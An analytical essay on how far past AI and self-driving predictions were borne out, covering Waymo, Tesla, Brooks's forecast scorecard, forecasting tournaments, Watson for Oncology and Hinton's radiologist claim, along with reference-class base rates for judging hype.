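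An average also doesn't show what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and Waymo's software could do this, but it sometimes sent staff a request to confirm the decision first. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. Waymo said it had introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Brooks thought Waymo had left a debugging feature in its software without enough people to support it.

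None of the safety measures would have given much warning of this. A car that waits at a dark traffic light injures nobody, so the wait does not appear in any crash or insurance study unless another vehicle hits the car. The cars can be much safer than human drivers and still bring traffic to a standstill in conditions that most people would manage.

Whether such a service is driverless depends on what its remote staff do. If they steered the cars, the cars would still have drivers. Waymo's staff give advice, and no one sits at the wheel, so "driverless" is a fair description, although the cars still need some human help. Replacing one driver per car with a few advisers for the whole fleet saves a company a lot of money, but less than it would save if the cars needed no help. The federal crash reports do not separate remote driving from remote advice, so researchers cannot use them to check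 what each company's staff do.

### What Tesla publishes

Tesla also has to file federal crash reports, but it does not publish driverless mileage by city and month, which researchers would need to calculate comparable crash rates. The safety figures it has promoted for years are mostly for driver assistance. They compare the number of miles its customers drive between crashes with the software on with an average for American drivers. These figures measure the software and the supervising driver together, so even very good figures would not show how often the car would crash without the driver.

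In December 2026, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Even if all of them had been driverless and nobody had died, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twenty times the national rate. The mileage is too small to show, from deaths alone, whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers, so the high upper bound isn't evidence that they are dangerous.

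Waymo publishes far more than Tesla, but California's reporting rule revealed the empty miles, the remote stops and the drop in rides over the summer. Without such a rule, outsiders have to guess. On 1 September 2026 Herger, in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimated Waymo's national total from the size of its fleets, starting with 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. The commission's data later showed that Waymo provided only about 1.25 million rides a month across all of California, including Los Angeles, in July and August. Nobody can check his national estimate in the same way, because no federal rule requires companies to report even how many miles their driverless cars have driven.

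## The record of sceptics and cautious forecasters

Companies and researchers have often promised too much, but that does not show that sceptics were better forecasters. A few sceptics made predictions specific enough to check, and since 2022 researchers have tested large groups of forecasters on AI progress.

### How to score a forecast

It is hard to say who was right when one person says "soon" and another says "I doubt it". The Brier score makes the comparison possible for people who give probabilities. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 1957 an optimist gave a computer an 80 per cent chance of beating the world chess champion by 1967 and a 90 per cent chance by 2000, while a sceptic gave 10 and 20 per cent:

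- By 1967 (it did not happen): optimist (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sceptic (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01
- By 2000 (it happened): optimist (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, sceptic (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

The optimist was wrong about the date and the sceptic was wrong about whether the machine would come, but both average 0.325 here. Someone who knew nothing about computers and said 50 per cent both times would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

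A score on one or two questions is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a person who gives ten unrelated events a 10 per cent chance each should expect one of them to happen. Most of the famous sceptics gave no probabilities, so judging them takes more interpretation.

### What Dreyfus said computers could not do

The best-known early attack on AI was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote for the research institute RAND (Dreyfus, 1965). It described a pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. One admirer of a geometry program had written that it found a proof which the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus pointed out that historians credit the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. He also reported that the chess program written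 by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old beginner.

Dreyfus thought these difficulties all arose because programs needed every relevant fact in explicit form. In his example of betting on a horse race, the horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A person keeps such possibilities at the edge of attention and notices when one of them matters. A program that examined them all would never finish, and one with a fixed list would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on this kind of judgement.

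| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Draughts, nim, reading a typed page | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | Success only to a small extent |
| Everyday activities without exact rules | Translating natural language, riddles, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Failure |

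He concluded that "the boundary is near" and that to remain optimistic bordered on self-delusion.

Muehlhauser read the paper half a century later and judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. The trouble with expert systems, twenty years after the paper, supports that criticism, since their builders kept running into facts that nobody had thought to write down. But digital computers now do well at all four kinds of activity. Dreyfus had argued that because nobody could write the rules for everyday skills, no digital computer could have those skills. He thought progress would need an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Today neural networks translate and recognise faces on ordinary digital computers. They learn these skills from examples instead of rules, as Dreyfus had noticed people do.

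Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that he used the term "digital computer" carelessly and that elsewhere in the paper he makes clear he means a computer programmed with the explicit, hand-written methods of his time. Much of the argument still holds on that reading, but it applies only to those methods and gives no reason to expect the field as a whole to fail.

The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, wrote an angry reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mentions with some pleasure that a machine had beaten Dreyfus at chess while his paper was in press. His better objection is that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus's theory of computation, Papert wrote, allowed no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, although some could already play it to some degree.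 He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Computer power did grow by that much. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone could do arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, the computer Minsky was offering bets on in 1961. Faster machines succeeded at chess by searching more positions, much as Papert's objection suggests. Translation and face recognition needed a different method as well as more power, so Dreyfus was right about the old programs for those tasks, though Papert was also right that those programs did not settle the matter.

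The reasoning of other early doubters varied a good deal in quality. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel rules out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser could not find where Taube explains why the theorem would not also rule out intelligent brains. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was much more careful. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years from programs that use rules of thumb, but nothing spectacular in that time from simulated nerve cells unless brain science made a breakthrough. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all. He also warned that people tend to extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, which often makes predictions far too conservative. Muehlhauser considers Shannon's expectations reasonable in hindsight. The track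 record of "the sceptics" therefore depends on whether it is judged by Taube, Dreyfus or Shannon.

### Brooks and "no earlier than"

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's forecasts have been much easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Of the 19 dates or limits in his table about cars, 15 are of this kind, three are "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050, and only one is a date by which something should have happened.

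The dates for nine of the fifteen predictions have passed or are close enough that Brooks has already judged them, and at least eight of the nine predictions have held or look safe. In the doubtful one, Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service before 2021, even one with fixed stops and restricted hours. Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020, but in the suburbs of Phoenix, so the prediction holds on a strict reading.

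Brooks's record is much better than that of the people he was answering. He keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made about self-driving cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. He recalls that readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

The form of Brooks's predictions helps his record, though. If something happens in 2030, a prediction of "no earlier than 2020" counts as right, while "no earlier than 2031" counts as wrong despite being only a year out. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every item in Brooks's table would also have a nearly perfect record so far.

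Under this rule, a prediction can count as correct even if its date is far too optimistic. Brooks said electric cars would make up 30 per cent of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share was below 8.5 per cent in 2025, so the prediction is safe, but in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, he calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". If he had given a probability for each year, a Brier score would have penalised that optimism.

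Brooks also expected some city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, to reserve it for driverless cars. That is the only deadline in his car table, and he now says it is in serious danger of being missed. In his space table, he expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, which will not happen. He acknowledges that he has tended to be too optimistic when predicting that something would happen by a given date.

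### The taxi service that came early

One of Brooks's predictions seems to have been too cautious. He wrote that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. Instead of marking the prediction wrong, he put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened while people behind the scenes do part of the work.

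His main reason is that the industry had promised cars that needed no human help, but Waymo's remote staff still advise its cars. He contrasts Waymo's cars with his current company's warehouse robots, which run without remote operators. He adds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own door.

Brooks gives an example from outside his house. In November 2025 a delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet from a lorry on a steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards it until it backed away. It tried twice more, then waited for some time, turned round in two stages and left. Brooks infers that a remote worker had told it to. He says a human driver would have understood the situation at once.

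Many readers in a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), were unconvinced, and several accused Brooks of moving the goalposts. One suspected that he would refuse to call the cars self-driving even if they needed help only once in a thousand miles. Another replied that cars that people operate are not self-driving by any sensible definition.

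Brooks has not applied one standard throughout, though he is right that Waymo has not delivered everything the industry promised. He had also predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and in mid-2026 he decided to count services with remote helpers towards that total. By this relaxed test, Waymo's San Francisco service is driverless, and his 2032 date was about eight years too late unless the complaint about drop-off points is enough to rule the service out. The relaxed test does not make his 50-city prediction wrong, because Waymo is nowhere near that number.

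He had also overestimated how much help the cars need. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed a remote worker stepped in every few miles. Waymo's California filing for the third quarter of 2026 implies one assisted stop about every 200 miles, or every 25 rides, though it may leave out advice given to moving cars.

Brooks judges another of his predictions more generously. In 2018 he expected the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as fulfilling that prediction. A Hacker News reader objected that these models are deep learning on a larger scale, and Brooks himself describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

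Brooks's most recent mistake is probably about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. By late November Tesla was running cars without safety monitors in eight metropolitan areas, and the new taxi was carrying the public in two of them. The fleet is still small, and Brooks might not call it a real service yet. Tesla's history of missed dates gave him good reason for doubt, but it was a poor guide to what the company would do in the next eleven months.

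### The tournament of 2022

Brooks chose his own questions and marks his own answers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organisers chose the questions and asked 169 people to forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

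Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

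| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Neither group had a product to sell, and both had every reason to be accurate. The superforecasters, who were more cautious, did worse on every question.

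The four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about one in 500. Those probabilities make the misses look more damning than they are, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, and anyone who underestimated it was bound to miss on several tests together.

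The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so neither optimism nor scepticism was an advantage in itself.

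Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula that continued the trend.

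### Forecasts for 2025

A few years later, people who expected fast progress were better at forecasting AI test scores. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about what would happen that year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so few groups would have been less sceptical. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, helped compare their median forecasts with the results.

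| Question | Value at time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
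| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact. The forecasters were too optimistic about software repairs and too pessimistic about security contests and computer tasks. On the security contests, some had not looked at the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate test forecasts than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

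The forecasters did worse on the wider effects of AI. They gave median probabilities of 60 per cent that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in computer security, 65 per cent for acting autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50 per cent each time. OpenAI assigns these ratings itself, so the forecasters were partly predicting what the company would be willing to say.

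The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken the correct figure to $19.2 billion at most, but it rose nearly fivefold. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade did not expect customers to spend so much so soon.

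The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. One question, with results published in February 2026, asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. Superforecasters had been the more doubtful group in 2022, but their median answer was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

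Not all the superforecasters thought the milestone would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes some of their reasons. Some pointed out that many of the questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data counts for more than judgement. Others said that when many AI systems take the test every two weeks, one will eventually beat the score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone, but readers can check the objections against the design of the test. The objections also show that a person can expect a high score early and still doubt what it measures.

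### The 95 per cent that failed

Claims that AI has disappointed need the same checks as claims that it has succeeded. In the summer of 2025 newspapers reported that 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI (AI that writes text or makes images) were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and three colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents.

The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 projects that companies had made public. They counted a specialised tool as successful if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved every employee ten minutes a day could therefore count as a failure if the company never measured the saving. The researchers acknowledged that their figures were based on interviews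 rather than company accounts. If the successful 5 per cent was a share of the 52 organisations interviewed, it represented two or three organisations.

The headline also changed the denominator. According to the study, 60 per cent of organisations had looked into specialised AI tools, 20 per cent had tried one out and 5 per cent had put one into successful use. On these figures, three quarters of the organisations that tried a tool had not succeeded with it. The result was much better for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40 per cent of organisations reported having deployed.

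Critics objected to the small sample and to counting a trial as a failure if its effect could not be found in the accounts. The researchers also had an interest in promoting connected AI agents of the kind NANDA works on. They blamed the poor results on tools that do not learn or remember, and recommended such agents instead. These objections do not show that most trials were succeeding. A quarter may be a good rate for new business software, but the study includes no comparison. People repeated the claim of 95 per cent failure because it sounded sober, though they would have challenged a company that claimed 95 per cent success.

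### When optimists and sceptics go wrong

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI models become impressive as fast as optimists expect, but useful only at the slower pace pessimists expect. Much of the record fits this view. Forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI models' test scores, while car companies and sellers of expert systems expected people to rely on their products sooner than they did. The climate forecasts suggest that the second mistake also occurs outside AI.

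There are major exceptions. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion by 1967 was about performance in a contest, and it was thirty years too early. The revenue forecasts for 2025 were about use, and they were far too low. Brooks's 2032 date was also about use. He admits to a similar surprise in space travel. He had made no prediction about the Falcon 9 rocket and did not foresee that its total launches would rise from 46 to 582 in eight years.

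The timing of growth explains these cases better than the difference between tests and use. Before a technology works well enough to spread, optimists repeatedly predict its arrival too early. Once it is growing by a large percentage every year, people who expect it to grow by a fixed amount predict too little, as Shannon warned. Chess programs in 1957 and Google's cars in 2012 were at the earlier stage, while language models in 2022, Waymo in 2024 and AI companies' revenue in 2025 were at the later one. The stage is much easier to identify afterwards, and this explanation was fitted to a handful of known cases, so it should be tested on new ones. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. They include how many people in rich countries are still in the labour force, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts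 gave a 9 per cent chance of Bostrom saying so, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent.

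## Whether past AI booms are a guide to present claims

Past failures are evidence about a claim made in 2026 only if that claim resembles the earlier ones. People who argue from hype assume that it does, because today's speakers have incentives similar to those of earlier speakers. But the new claim could fit more than one reference class, or group of comparable past cases. The choice matters a great deal, since success rates in the obvious classes range from zero to about 60 per cent.

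### Base rates for three reference classes

Suppose a company announces in December 2026 that its program already keeps a small shop's accounts as well as a qualified bookkeeper, and that it will do half of the country's bookkeeping by the end of 2028. A listener could compare these claims with earlier AI booms, with promises about AI products that set a deadline, or with claims about present ability that outsiders could check.

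The class of booms is tiny. Most histories recognise two that have ended, the early optimism of 1956 to 1973 and the expert systems of the 1980s. Both ended in disappointment, so the success rate is zero. If Haigh is right that there was no winter in the 1970s, only one clear case is left. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction for small samples. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance of success next time at

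(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the estimated chance that an AI boom will pay off is one half with no past cases, one third after one failure and one quarter after two. If the history of AI booms counts as one or two failures, it should lower a listener's estimate from 50 per cent only to between 25 and 33 per cent. Even if half of all booms paid off, two in a row would both fail a quarter of the time.

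For dated promises there are the eleven about driverless cars. One came true by its deadline, and five have come true by now.

Eight well-known cases give a rough idea of how often tested claims of AI ability hold up. The five that held up were MYCIN's prescriptions, Deep Blue's chess, IBM Watson's quiz-show victory, Google DeepMind's gold-medal score at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and Waymo's injury rate. The three that did not were Baidu's image-recognition score, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" label and Watson's advice on cancer.

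| Reference class | Cases | Came true | Simple rate | With Laplace's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms that have ended | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Dated promises, by the deadline | 11 | 1 | 9% | 15% |
| The same promises, by December 2026 | 11 | 5 | 45% | 46% |
| Tested claims of present ability | 8 | 5 | 63% | 60% |

None of these is a random sample. The low figure for deadlines is the most reliable, because other lists give similar results. Two of the 34 forecasts by Musk that have fallen due came true, and none of the 18 on Brooks's list did. The lists overlap, so they are not independent. The figure for ability is the least reliable, because someone who picked eight other cases could get a quite different rate. Companies also seldom submit a system to an outside test if they expect it to fail, so untested claims are probably true less often than tested ones.

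The claims in the bookkeeping announcement can be classed separately. The one about present ability belongs with MYCIN and Baidu, and the one about 2028 belongs with the robotaxis. But this still assumes that whatever made the old claims fail also affects the new ones, and counting past failures cannot show that.

### Why companies and researchers inflate their claims

Sociologists who study promises about technology call their subject the sociology of expectations. Its founding idea, that promises turn into requirements, comes from Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993). Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe the process as a cycle. For example, a laboratory might tell a ministry that robots will one day look after frail people at home. The promise is vague, but the ministry is interested. It funds a project and asks for something definite,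 such as a robot, ready within three years, that can lift an adult out of bed. The laboratory now has money, staff and a "protected space". Three years later it reports its results and makes a new promise. The gap between what was promised and what was built may shrink with each round, but it doesn't always.

Under this arrangement, a laboratory that makes modest promises never gets started. Promises also help bring about the future they describe, because others act on them, for instance by investing (Nerlich, 2017). A listener therefore has to allow for both the incentive to raise money, which makes the claim less reliable as evidence, and the money raised, which makes success somewhat more likely.

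Competition encourages bigger promises, because a company that promises less than its rivals looks as if it has fallen behind. Van Lente's cases included the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, and Japan's Fifth Generation plans put similar pressure on American and European governments in the 1980s. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, call expectations "wishful enactments of a desired future", and it is hard for one competitor to scale back such expectations while its rivals keep promoting them.

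People's confidence also depends on how close they are to the work. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance, called this pattern a "certainty trough", and *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) applies it to medicine. People who run the experiments feel unsure because they know how often experiments go wrong. Outsiders and competitors are doubtful too, often for moral or economic reasons. The people in between, who use or pay for the results without producing them, are the most certain.

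Brown and Michael interviewed people involved in transplanting animal organs into people. The researchers were mostly cautious, as MacKenzie's account predicts, but scientists became confident when they spoke as entrepreneurs. An entrepreneur can profit as soon as the share price rises. If the treatment never works, investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the loss, and by then the entrepreneur may have moved on to another new field.

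The interviews also illustrate the reference-class problem. Hopes for animal organs had faded, and Brown and Michael asked what this meant for stem cells, then a new field. Researchers close to laboratory work tended to expect the same disappointment. People further from the laboratory, especially potential users of the treatments, were more inclined to see stem cells as promising and separate from the old failures. Brown and Michael point out that both answers had practical effects, since a warning about the past makes it harder for a new field to win support. The study was small, but it is a useful reminder that saying "we have heard all this before" is also a way of competing for funding.

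### Which of these causes still operate

The need to raise money and the pressure from rivals are stronger than ever. *Beyond the AI hype* (2025), by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), mostly defends the view that AI will be transformative, but it concedes a good deal to the doubters. Investors typically valued software companies at about 12 times their yearly revenue, AI start-ups at about 30 times and OpenAI at about 46. A company valued at 46 times its revenue has to persuade people that it will grow enormously. CFG also describes "AI washing", in which businesses with little or no AI adopt the AI label because investors reward it.

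The delay between a claim and its test has changed more. Borup and Konrad note that the gap between promise and delivery is usually small for consumer products, because buyers soon find out what they have bought. Nobody could try Simon's general problem-solving machine in 1957, and very few people ever used MYCIN. Anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot to draft a contract and read the result. That limits how far a company can overstate what its product does today on ordinary tasks, though a user who is not a lawyer may miss the contract's mistakes. Users cannot yet test what the company says about 2028 or about a model it has not released.

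So the second step of the argument from hype is well supported for forecasts, but only partly for claims about products that millions of people already use.

### Senator's comparison of two booms

Ted Senator, an AI researcher, makes the fullest comparison between the present boom and an earlier one. In *Implications for AI Research* (2026), he looks at what became of expert systems once people understood their limits, and sets aside whether language models can reason.

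| | Expert systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge comes from | Rules that people wrote by hand | Text from the internet, which nobody has checked |
| Titles naming the technology at the main American AI conference | 8 in 1980 | 1 in 2022, 264 in 2025 |
| Investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024, for all corporate AI investment |
| Special hardware | Workstations made in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories | Chips from some of the world's most valuable companies |

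Senator sees one technique dominating research in both periods. He also sees a shortage of experts, which let them pick their sponsors in the 1980s, and he thinks this attitude put off many people who might have funded later work. He recalls that companies often started from the technology and then looked for a problem. The firms that sold empty "shells", which customers were meant to fill with their own rules, could not build a lasting business because writing the rules was the expensive part.

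The differences between expert systems and language models seem more important than the similarities. A language model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so the customer doesn't have to pay for encoding it, the step that ruined the companies selling expert-system shells. But that knowledge may be wrong, and it is spread over so many numerical weights that a person can hardly inspect it, whereas anyone could read MYCIN's rules.

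Senator suggests that an AI boom can end in three ways. In disillusionment, expectations prove unrealistic, funding dries up and researchers avoid the word "AI", as happened with expert systems. In realism, the boom subsides slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He thinks realism is the most likely outcome for language models, and hopes for it, but does not rule out explosion.

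His example of explosion is the internet, which shows that a boom can have more than one of these endings. Shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000 and many investors lost nearly everything, but the internet still changed the world. Someone could therefore predict that AI shares will crash while holding almost any view of what AI can do.

Senator supports his worry about disillusionment with the claim that 95 per cent of companies' trials of generative AI fail, a weak figure for the reasons already given. More informative evidence comes from late 2026, when OpenAI reported in *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven. American sellers of expert-system tools had revenue of about $105 million in 1989, or roughly $270 million in 2025 prices. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning revenue at a combined annual rate of $30.4 billion,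 more than 100 times as much. But on Senator's figures, investment has also grown about 85-fold after inflation, though the 2024 figure covers all kinds of corporate AI spending. This loose comparison suggests that revenue and investment have grown by similar factors, so we can't tell from the size of the boom how it will end.

The evidence on capability is stronger. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. No expert system improved like that on such varied work. In the same month, though, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

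The technology consultancy Gartner (2026) wrote in October that investment in AI remained strong but that companies got uneven value from it. These facts are strong evidence against a disillusionment in which people discover that the systems can't do much, and weaker evidence against one in which the systems work but earn too little to repay investors.

CFG gives further reasons for treating this boom as different. Past technologies did not help to design their successors, whereas AI already writes code and helps to improve chips. The same model can switch from legal drafting to research with only a new instruction. According to an OpenAI employee, the price of using the company's models fell by 99 per cent in 18 months, while the price of solar panels took nearly 40 years to fall that far.

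People say "this time is different" in every boom, so a difference is useful only if it bears on why an earlier boom failed. The falling price of AI is one such difference, because customers abandoned expert systems partly over the cost of keeping them running. It is also easy to check against OpenAI's published prices. The claim that AI will speed up its own development is more of a forecast, and this comparison supports it less because no earlier boom tested it.

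### Watson for Oncology

In the years between the expert systems and the chatbots, IBM invested heavily in AI for medicine. Its program Watson had beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a version of it, Watson for Oncology, to suggest the treatments they preferred. A doctor elsewhere could enter a patient's details and get a list of suggested treatments with supporting articles. IBM promoted it as a way to bring a leading hospital's expertise to patients around the world.

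Watson's rate of agreement with doctors varied between hospitals. At a hospital in Bangalore, a study whose authors included IBM employees found that Watson's suggestions matched local specialists' decisions in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. At a hospital in South Korea, researchers found agreement in only 49 per cent of 656 colon cancer cases, partly because Korean and American practice differed. Neither result shows whether patients would have lived longer on Watson's advice, because the doctors could have been wrong where they agreed or disagreed with it. MYCIN's evaluation forty years earlier had dealt with this problem better by using blind grading.

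In 2018 the health news site STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. The documents also showed that its trainers had used a few invented patients instead of real records. In one test case, Watson suggested that a man with severe bleeding take a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent $62 million on a separate Watson system that never got past the pilot stage. The university auditors who reported this examined contracts and payments, and said they were not judging how well the system worked. IBM sold most of its Watson health business to an investment firm in 2022.

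Anyone who doubted Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* was wrong, but IBM was also wrong to treat it as evidence of how Watson would perform in cancer care. *Jeopardy!* questions have one agreed answer, which somebody has usually written down, while oncologists often disagree and have to weigh a patient's age, other illnesses and insurance. Watson for Oncology also needed specialists to spend time supplying and updating its treatment preferences, just as the expert systems had. The new technology had not removed that obstacle, so a sceptic who knew the history of the 1980s had good reason to doubt Watson for Oncology.

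### The forecast about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now". He predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hospitals did not follow the advice to stop training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, vacancies were at an all-time high, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, about 48 per cent more than ten years before. Radiologists in the United States train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking new trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out in about 2021, during a shortage.

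Hinton was much closer to the truth about the images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, and most went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers and read 44 per cent fewer scans. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not show that software can do the job alone. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

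Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital might need a third fewer radiologists. The reduction could be smaller, because doctors may well order more scans once reading them becomes quicker and cheaper. Senator likewise argues that solving diagnosis with the medical expert systems did little for doctors, because diagnosis is a small part of their work.

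The certainty trough seems to fit this case because Hinton, though as close to deep learning as anyone alive, was a long way from the work of a radiology department. Someone can know exactly how a program learns to recognise a tumour and have only a vague idea of what a radiologist's job involves. When a computer scientist predicts the end of a profession, it makes sense to give much more weight to their claims about the program than to their claims about the profession.

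### The Gartner hype cycle

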